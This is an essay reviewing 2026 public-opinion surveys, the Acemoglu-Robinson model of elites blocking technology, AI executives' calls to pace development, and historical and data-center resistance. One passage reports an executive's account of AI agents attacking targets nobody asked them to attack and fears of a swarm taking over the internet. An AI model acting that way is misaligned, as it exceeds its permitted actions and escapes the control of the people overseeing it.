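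Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes the people who were most optimistic and most worried about AI. The optimists expected AI to help workers and bring consumers lower prices and better products, and they favored policies that help people adapt, such as retraining. The worried group expected companies to replace workers and consumers to suffer, and they preferred policies that would slow or stop job losses. These beliefs tended to follow party lines.

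This fits the idea that people judge AI by its winners and losers, but Borwein and colleagues could not assign beliefs at random. Voters may want to regulate AI because they think it will harm workers. Or a long-standing distrust of big business may lead them both to expect that harm and to want regulation. In that case, evidence that the gains were spreading might not change their support for regulation much.

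The AP-NORC poll found a partisan gap in 2026 too, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI, innovation and protecting workers. They disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. Because most Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast, it seems too simple to describe one party as for AI and the other as against it.

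Politicians may struggle to turn worry about AI into support for redistribution. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues gave most of their 11,418 respondents a statement by a fictitious politician. One version warned that AI and automation would reduce the number of jobs, one promised that they would create jobs, and one was balanced. The warning increased the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But it raised support for redistribution only slightly, about as much as the optimistic statement did.

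That experiment may no longer reflect American campaigns. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by October 2026 data centers had become prominent in major midterm races. Voters who hear about AI from real candidates they already like or dislike may divide more sharply than people who read a fictitious statement.

### Which controller people would accept

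In December 2025, in the largest of these experiments, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries how AI should be regulated and by whom (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government or technology firms would set the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

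Safety had by far the largest effect. Proposals that aimed at safety won roughly 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that aimed at innovation, a difference of 12 percentage points. These averages include many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won about 60% of the time. The gaps between government and company rules, and between international and national rules, were only about a quarter as large. In a direct contest, government rules would beat company rules by about 53% to 47%.

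Those smaller preferences look fragile. Respondents picked whichever proposal they saw first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than whether a government or a company wrote the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the features in both positions, so this habit doesn't distort the averages. But the preference for government was three to four points weaker in a respondent's first set of choices than in later sets, a difference about as large as the whole effect. Many respondents may therefore have had no real opinion when they started.

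The results also varied by country.

| | Aim | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Safety, weakly | Government | National |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
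| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

In China and India, the preference for safety is statistically significant only if Lundgren and Tallberg do not weight the sample to match the population. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries without a preference for international rules. This matters for the joint project Forethought drafted, which would need American support. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, warns against generalizing across cultures and regions.

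It is also hard to predict from these results which controller people would accept, because Lundgren and Tallberg asked only who should write the rules. Someone can want the government to regulate AI companies because they expect the companies to keep running AI, so preferring government rules doesn't imply supporting nationalization. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference even about whether government or firms should write the rules.

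Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites and other respondents wanted broadly similar things. They counted respondents as elite if they had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Elites put less emphasis on safety and had a stronger preference for government over technology firms. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is more likely to be a chance result than their main findings. Politicians may also differ from the public. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and documents systematic differences in how the two groups expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers.

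Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, asked more directly about control in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. In spring 2025, the researchers asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight at all, and "none of the above". More people chose "none of the above" than any other answer.

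Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is plausible, since few people have thought about who should operate an AI more capable than themselves. But the list had no separate "don't know", so respondents could equally have chosen "none of the above" because they had considered every option and rejected them all. People with no opinion might accept whatever arrangement is adopted, while people who rejected every option might oppose any of them. Knowing how many respondents are in each group would be very useful for predicting a backlash.

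The two partnerships came next, and more than half of those who picked one of the six options chose one of these. The US government and private firms each had moderate support. This is surprising at first, because the same respondents valued national leadership. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least that high.

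Sargent and colleagues then looked at how people's attitudes related to their choices. For each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring advanced AI, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. People more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. People with household incomes of $100,000 or more had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership as those with incomes under $25,000. These are correlations from one survey in one country.

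The American respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference for international rules, yet a multinational partnership was among the top choices in the RAND survey. The wording may explain some of the difference. "Partnership" sounds friendly, and the phrase "multinational partnership" doesn't specify how much power the United States would have. An American who imagines a US-led group of allies might choose it and still object to the kill switches that Forethought would give to eight other governments.

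Partnerships may also look better when compared with the alternatives. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Federal control would put AI under whichever party wins elections, and many adults don't seem to want either party in charge of it.

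### Danger, jobs, money and voice

According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the similar results for human control and protecting workers don't show what people would give up for either.

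The experiments don't settle that question either. Ehret's respondents weighed jobs against privacy and discrimination. The effects were similar in size, though privacy mattered more in Germany and jobs mattered more in Chile. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents weighed innovation against "people's safety against AI harms", which in the workplace could include losing a job. So the 12-point gap in favor of safety may reflect fear of unemployment as well as physical danger. The preference for safety was about as strong for the workplace as for policing and warfare, which suggests that people weren't thinking only of autonomous weapons.

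Some evidence suggests that this concern for safety is not really about inequality. Lundgren and Tallberg measured people's ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made much the same choices about AI. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, cared more about safety than others did. However, none of the proposals included sharing the gains, so respondents who cared about inequality had no way to show it.

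Distrust of AI companies was not the main reason for wanting regulation either. Support for regulating AI averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale across the seven countries, and people who trusted technology firms were not significantly less supportive than people who didn't. Trust seems to matter more when people decide who should be in charge, and the RAND survey found no single favorite for that role.

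On this evidence, most public unease is about losing work and about AI doing harm. Unequal gains add to it, but Vesely and Amaris found only a modest effect, and support for profit sharing in Ramamurti's poll doesn't show that people would refuse AI without it. The premise that people judge AI by what they gain is therefore partly right, because they react to jobs and prices, which affect their own lives. A dividend could replace some of a lost wage, but it wouldn't reassure someone who fears an uncontrollable AI.

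The part of the premise about having a say is almost untested. None of these experiments varied whether citizens could vote on how a company used its AI, elect some of its directors or remove the people in charge. The term "human control" could mean control by seven founders or one president. People may like partnerships because no single partner could do as it pleased, but Sargent and colleagues did not ask for their reasons. Nor did any of the researchers ask people whether they would give up a say in return for profits, as Anthropic's shareholders did.

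## When elites allow a powerful technology and when they block it

Most people can do little about AI beyond answering surveys and voting, but a president can veto a law and a chief executive can delay a model's release. In surveys, elites want much the same from AI as everyone else, but they also have political offices, companies and influence that AI could strengthen or take away. Keeping these may matter more to them than a share of AI's profits.

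In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) asked why some governments refused technologies that would have made their countries richer. They argued that rulers may block a useful technology if it would make them easier to remove, even when a bigger economy would bring in more tax revenue. They call this the political replacement effect.

### The ruler's choice

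Acemoglu and Robinson's model has one ruler and many identical citizens. In each period, events happen in this order:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, which costs nothing and raises everyone's output.
2. Chance determines how much it would cost the country to replace the ruler. The cost can be negative, for instance if the ruler is incompetent.
3. The citizens keep or replace the ruler, depending on which leaves them better off.
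4. If there is a new ruler, that ruler decides whether to adopt the technology.
5. Whoever is in power collects taxes. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

A new ruler always adopts the technology, because it raises tax revenue and citizens cannot replace the ruler again in that period. Citizens therefore know that they can get the technology by replacing a ruler who refuses it. If it would raise output by half, they will replace that ruler unless the upheaval would cost them more than half of current output. If their ruler has already adopted the technology, they have the gain either way, so they replace the ruler only if the change would itself make them better off.

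A ruler may have good reason to refuse a new technology, because it can make the ruler easier to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson describe three ways this can happen. The technology can enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who can then fund a challenge. It can cause unrest in places where the ruler has stationed few troops. And a ruler who won power under the old conditions may be less well suited to the new ones.

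The ruler adopts the technology if *a* × *p* is at least *q*, where *a* is the factor by which the technology multiplies output, *p* is the ruler's chance of staying in power after adopting it, and *q* is the chance after refusing it.

Citizens can't credibly promise to compensate a ruler who fears losing power if he adopts a new technology, even when the deal would leave everyone better off. Once the ruler has lost power, the citizens have no reason to pay and he can't make them. Elites who lose money but keep their power don't face this problem, because they can use that power to take a share of the gains. British landowners, for example, accepted industrialization even though it reduced the value of land. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, elites care more about keeping political power than about their immediate gains, and a dividend won't win over a politician who expects AI to end their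 career.

### Which rulers block

The simplified example below covers one period and uses invented odds. Adopting the technology raises the ruler's income from 1 to 1.5. Expected income is income multiplied by the chance of staying in power.

| Ruler | Chance of survival if refusing | Chance of survival if adopting | Expected income if refusing | Expected income if adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
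| Highly contested | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.525 | Adopt |
| Secure | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.455 | Adopt |
| Partly secure | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Block |

The highly contested ruler will probably lose power anyway, and refusing the technology makes that more likely. The secure ruler accepts a slightly higher risk of losing power in return for 50% more income. The partly secure ruler has a strong position under the old technology but would lose much of that strength under the new one. With these incomes, a ruler blocks the technology whenever adopting it would cut the ruler's chance of staying in power by more than a third.

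More political competition can therefore make things worse. A secure ruler who allows new technology may start blocking it when facing a serious challenge, and allow it again only when competition becomes fierce.

Rulers are also more likely to block a technology if power brings them income that the technology wouldn't increase, such as rent from estates worked by serfs. Suppose adopting it would raise a ruler's tax income from 1 to 1.5 but reduce the chance of staying in power from 0.90 to 0.65. With only tax income, the ruler would expect 0.975 from adopting and 0.90 from refusing, and would adopt. If power also brought a fixed rent of 1, adopting would be worth 1.625 and refusing 1.8, so the ruler would block. A constitution that limits what rulers can take for themselves makes them less afraid of new technology.

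A foreign enemy has the opposite effect. Suppose the partly secure ruler in the table also faces possible invasion, and the country has a 0.9 chance of escaping conquest with the technology and a 0.6 chance without it. Adopting is now worth 0.675 and refusing only 0.54, so a ruler who would otherwise have blocked the technology adopts it.

### Industrialization in the nineteenth century

Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to explain why some countries industrialized much earlier than others. Landowners controlled British politics in the early nineteenth century, and the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906. Because the landowners extended the vote slowly and many also had money in trade, they could let factories spread without expecting to lose power soon.

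Before the revolutions of 1848, the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. They later allied with the industrialists, which secured their political position and won them trade protection for their farm products. Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the upper house of the new German Empire, which let Prussia's conservative elite block most laws it disliked. Germany then industrialized quickly.

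The United States had no comparable landed aristocracy outside the South. Just before independence, between 50% and 80% of white men could vote, compared with 10% to 15% of men in Britain. Politicians had to compete for those votes, and from 1817 federal and state governments subsidized transport and industry instead of obstructing them.

In Russia and Austria-Hungary, absolute monarchs and landowners had large incomes from feudal estates and good reason to fear revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson report that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. Emperor Francis of Austria refused to approve a steam railroad "lest revolution might come into the country." After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II began building railways and freed the serfs. Industrial workers then gathered in the cities and helped make the revolution of 1905, so the earlier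 tsars' fears had some basis.

Japan also industrialized under foreign pressure, after American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. To avoid losing control in the process, its leaders strengthened the central government, left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to it, and adopted a constitution modeled on Prussia's that kept real power with the oligarchy.

These cases make the theory plausible, but they are weak tests of it, because nobody measured how secure a ruler felt in 1830. Acemoglu and Robinson inferred it from institutions and events, already knowing which countries had industrialized. Ottoman sultans and Chinese emperors look secure, yet both empires often resisted modernization. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that change would have taken away much of these rulers' security, or that they were less secure than they look. In 1807, for example, judges, soldiers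 and landholders deposed Sultan Selim III after he tried to reform the army and the economy. That explanation may well be right, but the theory is hard to disprove if its defenders can reclassify the rulers who don't seem to fit it.

Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists* describes a later study by Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra, which covered 102 countries between 1980 and 2005. The study compared an index of economic freedom with a score running from full autocracy to full democracy. Countries at either end tended to adopt more free-market reforms than those in the middle, as the theory predicts. Corrupt governments adopted fewer reforms, and governments facing a higher risk of international violence adopted more. Education made little difference, although Acemoglu and Robinson had expected an educated workforce to make blocking less likely. The study supports the idea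 that partly secure rulers resist change, but it measured market reforms, not the adoption of technology. An autocracy score is also only a rough guide to how secure a ruler is.

### AI executives

An AI executive's position is closest to that of the highly contested ruler. A company that holds back a new model may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described this pressure. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

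In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

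On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the legislation's main elements, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and government power to block the training or release of a model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

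Executives who say this may mean it. In his September essay, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. An executive who believes that has a reason to slow down that Acemoglu and Robinson's model omits, because the technology could take control away from everybody, including its developers.

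David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry uses regulation to serve itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small, customized models can't. For example, a $10 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $20 million. Even if Sacks is right about this, he may be wrong to oppose the plan, because a rule can protect large companies and also reduce danger. Safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks has a political interest too, because he advises an administration that wants AI companies to expand quickly.

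There are other reasons to suspect the executives' motives. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Berkowitz suggests that asking for regulation may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown designed by others.

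The companies' voluntary steps don't settle the question. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own waiting period before a new model can help improve the next one. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this period is only 14 days, far less than Amodei wants the law to require. An executive might choose a short wait out of sincere concern that a longer one would hand the lead to less careful rivals, or cynically, because it sacrifices little. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company much, although share prices can move for many reasons. Altman gave up something larger in September when he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

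A rule that slowed the leading company more than its competitors would be a better test. A leader who cared only about profit would oppose it, while one who feared the technology might not.

### Elected politicians

American politicians also face strong competition, so Acemoglu and Robinson's model would seem to predict that they will welcome AI. But the model assumes that all citizens are alike and that the technology makes them all richer. If many voters instead expect AI to take their jobs or endanger them, competition for votes gives politicians a reason to restrain it.

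That describes many Democrats in 2026. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that these Democrats were pressing for a stronger federal response, and Berkowitz reported that Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that his party should "go on offense to protect workers and kids." He also wanted Democrats to make an issue of data centers and the industry's political donations. Murphy may sincerely want to protect workers, but Curi found that many Democrats also saw an easy way to win votes. These motives are hard to separate in a democracy because politicians are supposed to gain from doing what voters want.

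President Trump took the opposite position, calling efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy," and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. On September 29, Trump announced an accord with technology executives. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary standards that include independent audits. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local objections. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump may believe that faster progress will make the country richer and stronger. Murphy instead attributes Trump's position to his closeness to the billionaires who profit from that progress.

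Neither party is entirely united on AI. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Sanders was due to speak at the same AI conference as Trump's ally Steve Bannon. Politicians who want regulation also don't necessarily trust the executives who ask for it. Curi reported that administration officials were angry with Anthropic because Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the government after finishing its reviews. Anthropic also circulated a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed overriding them, and then retreated from parts of the bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of wanting to stop states from regulating AI.

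Congress also differs from the ruler in the model, who has to act for a new technology to spread. American companies can develop AI unless somebody stops them, so a divided or distracted Congress allows it by default, even if most members would like stricter rules. Republican Senator Rick Scott, asked about AI legislation, pointed out that Congress hadn't even passed a budget. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new AI law. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to Parekh, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

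### Owners of other businesses

How a business owner outside the AI industry responds to AI depends on whether it threatens only some of the firm's profits or also the owner's political influence. Owners who keep their influence can ask for compensation, as the Junkers did when they won protection for their crops. An insurer that depends on one AI supplier might lobby for price controls or guaranteed access to the supplier's models, but would have little reason to oppose AI altogether.

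Business owners outside the AI industry have more reason to resist if AI companies become so rich that politicians stop listening to anyone else. In Carvalho's scenario, the AI industry absorbs much of the economy with government help, which would put these owners in a similar position to landowners facing a rising industrial class. By then they might be too weak to block anything. If they can see this coming, they have reason to act early, for instance by supporting antitrust cases or rules that make it easier to change suppliers. They would be protecting themselves, but they could also sincerely argue that competition is good for the public.

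Companies that sell to the AI industry have different interests again. Parekh reports that Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China, citing national security. Nvidia benefits from more customers for its chips, and Anthropic benefits from fewer capable competitors. Both men may believe what they say about the national interest, but each has taken the side that suits his company.

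### One-party states and foreign rivals

The Chinese Communist Party looks secure in power. Reason notes that China's economic freedom score rose from 3.74 in 1980 to 6.16 in 2010, while its democracy score, on a scale from −10 to +10, stayed at −7 for decades. A party that survived such large economic changes may expect to survive AI too. It also has a more direct reason to adopt AI, since local governments have already used facial recognition to suppress unrest.

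Party leaders may want AI to make the country richer and safer from foreign pressure, and to keep them in power. Both are reasons to adopt it in a form they control. They have more reason to block uses that would help citizens organize, such as running uncensored models on private computers. A ruling party can therefore promote AI in general while banning the kinds that threaten its rule.

Rivalry with China also affects what American elites will accept. Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt in September, and Sacks argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

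The fear of China may be sincere, but it also helps anyone who wants to avoid regulation or sell more to the government. Some cooperation remains possible despite that fear. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward an AI incident hotline with China. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had turned down calls for broader work on safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

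Acemoglu and Robinson's treatment of foreign threats is too simple for AI competition between the United States and China. In their model, a ruler can respond to a foreign country's level of technology but can't influence it. If China speeds up because the United States does, faster American adoption increases the threat that was supposed to justify it. An agreement to slow down could make both countries safer if each could check that the other was complying, but the model doesn't allow for such an agreement.

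### Technology that strengthens the ruler

The model also assumes that adopting a useful technology is always good for the country, because the technology costs nothing and can't escape anyone's control. A planner who cared only about total output would never refuse it, so every ruler who blocks it looks selfish. A politician who delays the release of an AI system may be protecting their career, or may be right that the system is too dangerous to release.

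Rulers have the least reason to block a technology that makes them harder to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson note that rulers always adopt a technology that raises output without raising their risk of replacement. AI could even lower that risk by weakening strikes and protests and by doing the work of officials who might refuse orders.

A ruler might then adopt AI even if it made the country poorer. Suppose AI raised the ruler's chance of survival from 0.50 to 0.90 but cut the ruler's income by 40%, from 1 to 0.6. The ruler's expected income would still rise, from 0.50 to 0.54. The citizens would be worse off and less able to do anything about it. This danger differs from the problem Acemoglu and Robinson set out to explain, which is why rulers block technologies that help their citizens.

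The same can happen without a dictator. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, distinguishes the power that laws give people from the power they get from money and organization, which they can use to influence legislators. Together, these two kinds of power shape economic rules, which determine who has money later. An AI company that used its profits to gain political influence and secure favorable rules could become more secure each time its technology improved. Its executives would then have a strong reason to allow advanced AI, whatever other people thought of it.

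## When discontent has stopped or slowed a technology

Executives who profit from advanced AI will keep building it unless other people can make that difficult or unprofitable, and most people who dislike a technology never manage to. Suppose an insurer lays off a clerk after adopting AI. The clerk has to blame the AI, though a recession or a bad manager might equally be at fault. The clerk then has to find other people who feel the same way and will give up their evenings or risk arrest. They need something they can block or damage, such as a building permit, a politician's majority or a machine. They also have to persist even if the company sues them, moves elsewhere or calls the police. Discontent can fail at any of these steps, so surveys that measure it are a poor guide to its effect.

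### Machine breakers in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) argued in *The machine breakers* that many of them had nothing against new machines. In the East Midlands they smashed old and new knitting frames alike to make employers improve their pay. Unions hardly existed, and breaking frames let workers scattered across many villages stop production and keep strikebreakers out. The Luddites also had plenty of local sympathy. Nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on them, although many small employers must have known who they were. They still lost, because the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808.

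The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, when farmworkers attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a machine made each worker five to ten times as productive. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared 9,674 parishes to test whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with the machines and 13.6% of those without. That gap could be misleading if, for instance, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the paper also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more riotous before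 then.

By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth counted machines from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, which missed most of them. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had advertisements mentioning one. Each recorded machine may therefore stand for several real ones. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence for how many riots each machine caused.

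Even so, about three-quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, perhaps because workers there could leave for other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where laborers used to graze animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are less reliable. If they are right, unrest over AI will depend heavily on whether people who lose their jobs can find others. AI that could do most cognitive work would leave office workers with fewer other jobs to take.

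The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet Hobsbawm thought the riots were probably the most effective machine breaking of all. The laborers soon lost the wage increases they had won, but threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier draft of Voth and Caprettini's study, found some support for this. Between 1832 and 1853, a parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than a parish that had experienced them. The published article leaves this result out, and the parishes that rioted may have differed in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

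One likely reason the Swing rioters had more lasting success than the Luddites is that their employers were half-hearted about the machines. Hobsbawm describes farmers who left threshing machines out for the rioters to destroy, and magistrates who advised farmers to stop using them. A farmer without a machine could still hire people to thresh by hand. Textile manufacturers faced more pressure to mechanize, because most who bought new machines did so to avoid being bankrupted by competitors who already had them. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can say how much of the success in 1830 was due to the laborers and how much to the farmers' reluctance. But his account suggests that resistance to AI would work best on businesses that could manage without it, and worst on those whose rivals use it.

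Opponents of nuclear power in Austria stopped it through a referendum. In November 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant has never run. The opponents had only one plant to block, they could do it with one vote, and nobody yet relied on its electricity. AI is harder to stop this way, because a company that can't build a data center in one place can build it in another and serve the same customers.

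### From petitions to ballots

The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues shows that many people can be discontented with a technology while few act to restrain it. Among respondents who had not read a political statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed one. Just over half of those signed a petition asking the government both to promote AI and to protect workers, while 36%, or about 1% of the whole sample, signed one that asked only for protection.

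The survey probably made people look more passive than they are, because respondents could sign only through a link at the very end. The polling company wouldn't allow it earlier. A small minority can also matter locally. In a town of 10,000 adults, 3% is 300 people, enough to fill a council meeting.

None of the political messages made people more willing to sign a petition. An optimistic statement about AI reduced the share willing to sign by 3 percentage points, and a balanced one reduced it by 3.5 points. The warning about job losses had increased demand for government intervention, but it did not significantly change willingness to sign. In a follow-up survey about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had vanished. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians avoided the subject because most voters held moderate views and nobody knew who would win or lose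 from AI.

The main survey ended on November 4, 2024, the day before the US presidential election. AI hardly featured in party platforms then, but by October 2026 data centers had become prominent in major midterm races. A data center is a more definite target than AI in general because it has an address and needs permits, and its neighbors can often vote for the officials who grant them. Voting also takes less initiative than signing a petition online, because a few organizers can put a question on the ballot and everyone else answers it when they vote for governor. These differences may explain why a public that seems passive in an experiment can seem determined at an election.

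### Texas pauses approvals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data centers. Congress has not enacted one, but states and towns have gone further.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted approvals for data centers to connect to the state's power grid until regulators had audited them. ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) described a growing public backlash and said developers would have to disclose their tax breaks, power use and water use. Abbott said he did this because rising demand for electricity could make the grid less reliable, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. On September 21 he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers, according to Hawkins's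 *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026).

Gov. Abbott's pause on Texas data center approvals was less drastic than it sounds. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but many other projects fell outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). The grid operator had already planned to audit several of the proposals (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026), so some of the delay might have happened anyway. The operator expected to finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). The regulator was processing environmental permits again by November 17, eight weeks after the order that paused them (Foxhall, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

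Abbott had lost his bid for reelection by then. His defeat is weak evidence about AI as an election issue, because he had paused data centers himself and his party did badly across the country. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats nationwide and took the Texas House.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

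Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters decided on data centers directly. On November 3, voters sided with restricting data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 measures that limited or opposed them and defeating 13 that favored them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The table groups the 40 results in Bonatesta's list by effect.

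| Effect of the vote | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers completely | 5 |
| Banned them with exceptions, or banned only large ones | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Kept particular sites closed to them | 5 |
| Added conditions, such as zoning rules or a further public vote | 5 |
| Rejected a village's negotiating terms with a developer | 1 |
| Expressed an opinion without legal force | 9 |

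Voters made these refusals by secret ballot, and 17 of the measures banned at least some data centers. They also favored limits in all six local contests held before November 3.

But the places that voted were not a random sample of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project and residents are already angry. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 40 results, including eight of the twelve partial bans, and four of its measures concerned land in one city, Wilmington. The votes show that opponents can win easily where they are organized, but they don't show how an average American town would vote.

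Officials have also acted without a referendum. DCD reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data center applications. Loudoun has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world, so its residents have more experience than most people of living near them.

### Bills, water and profits

Most reported reasons for opposing data centers concern their effects on nearby residents. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. These are journalists' accounts of why people voted as they did, so they don't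 show how many voters had each reason.

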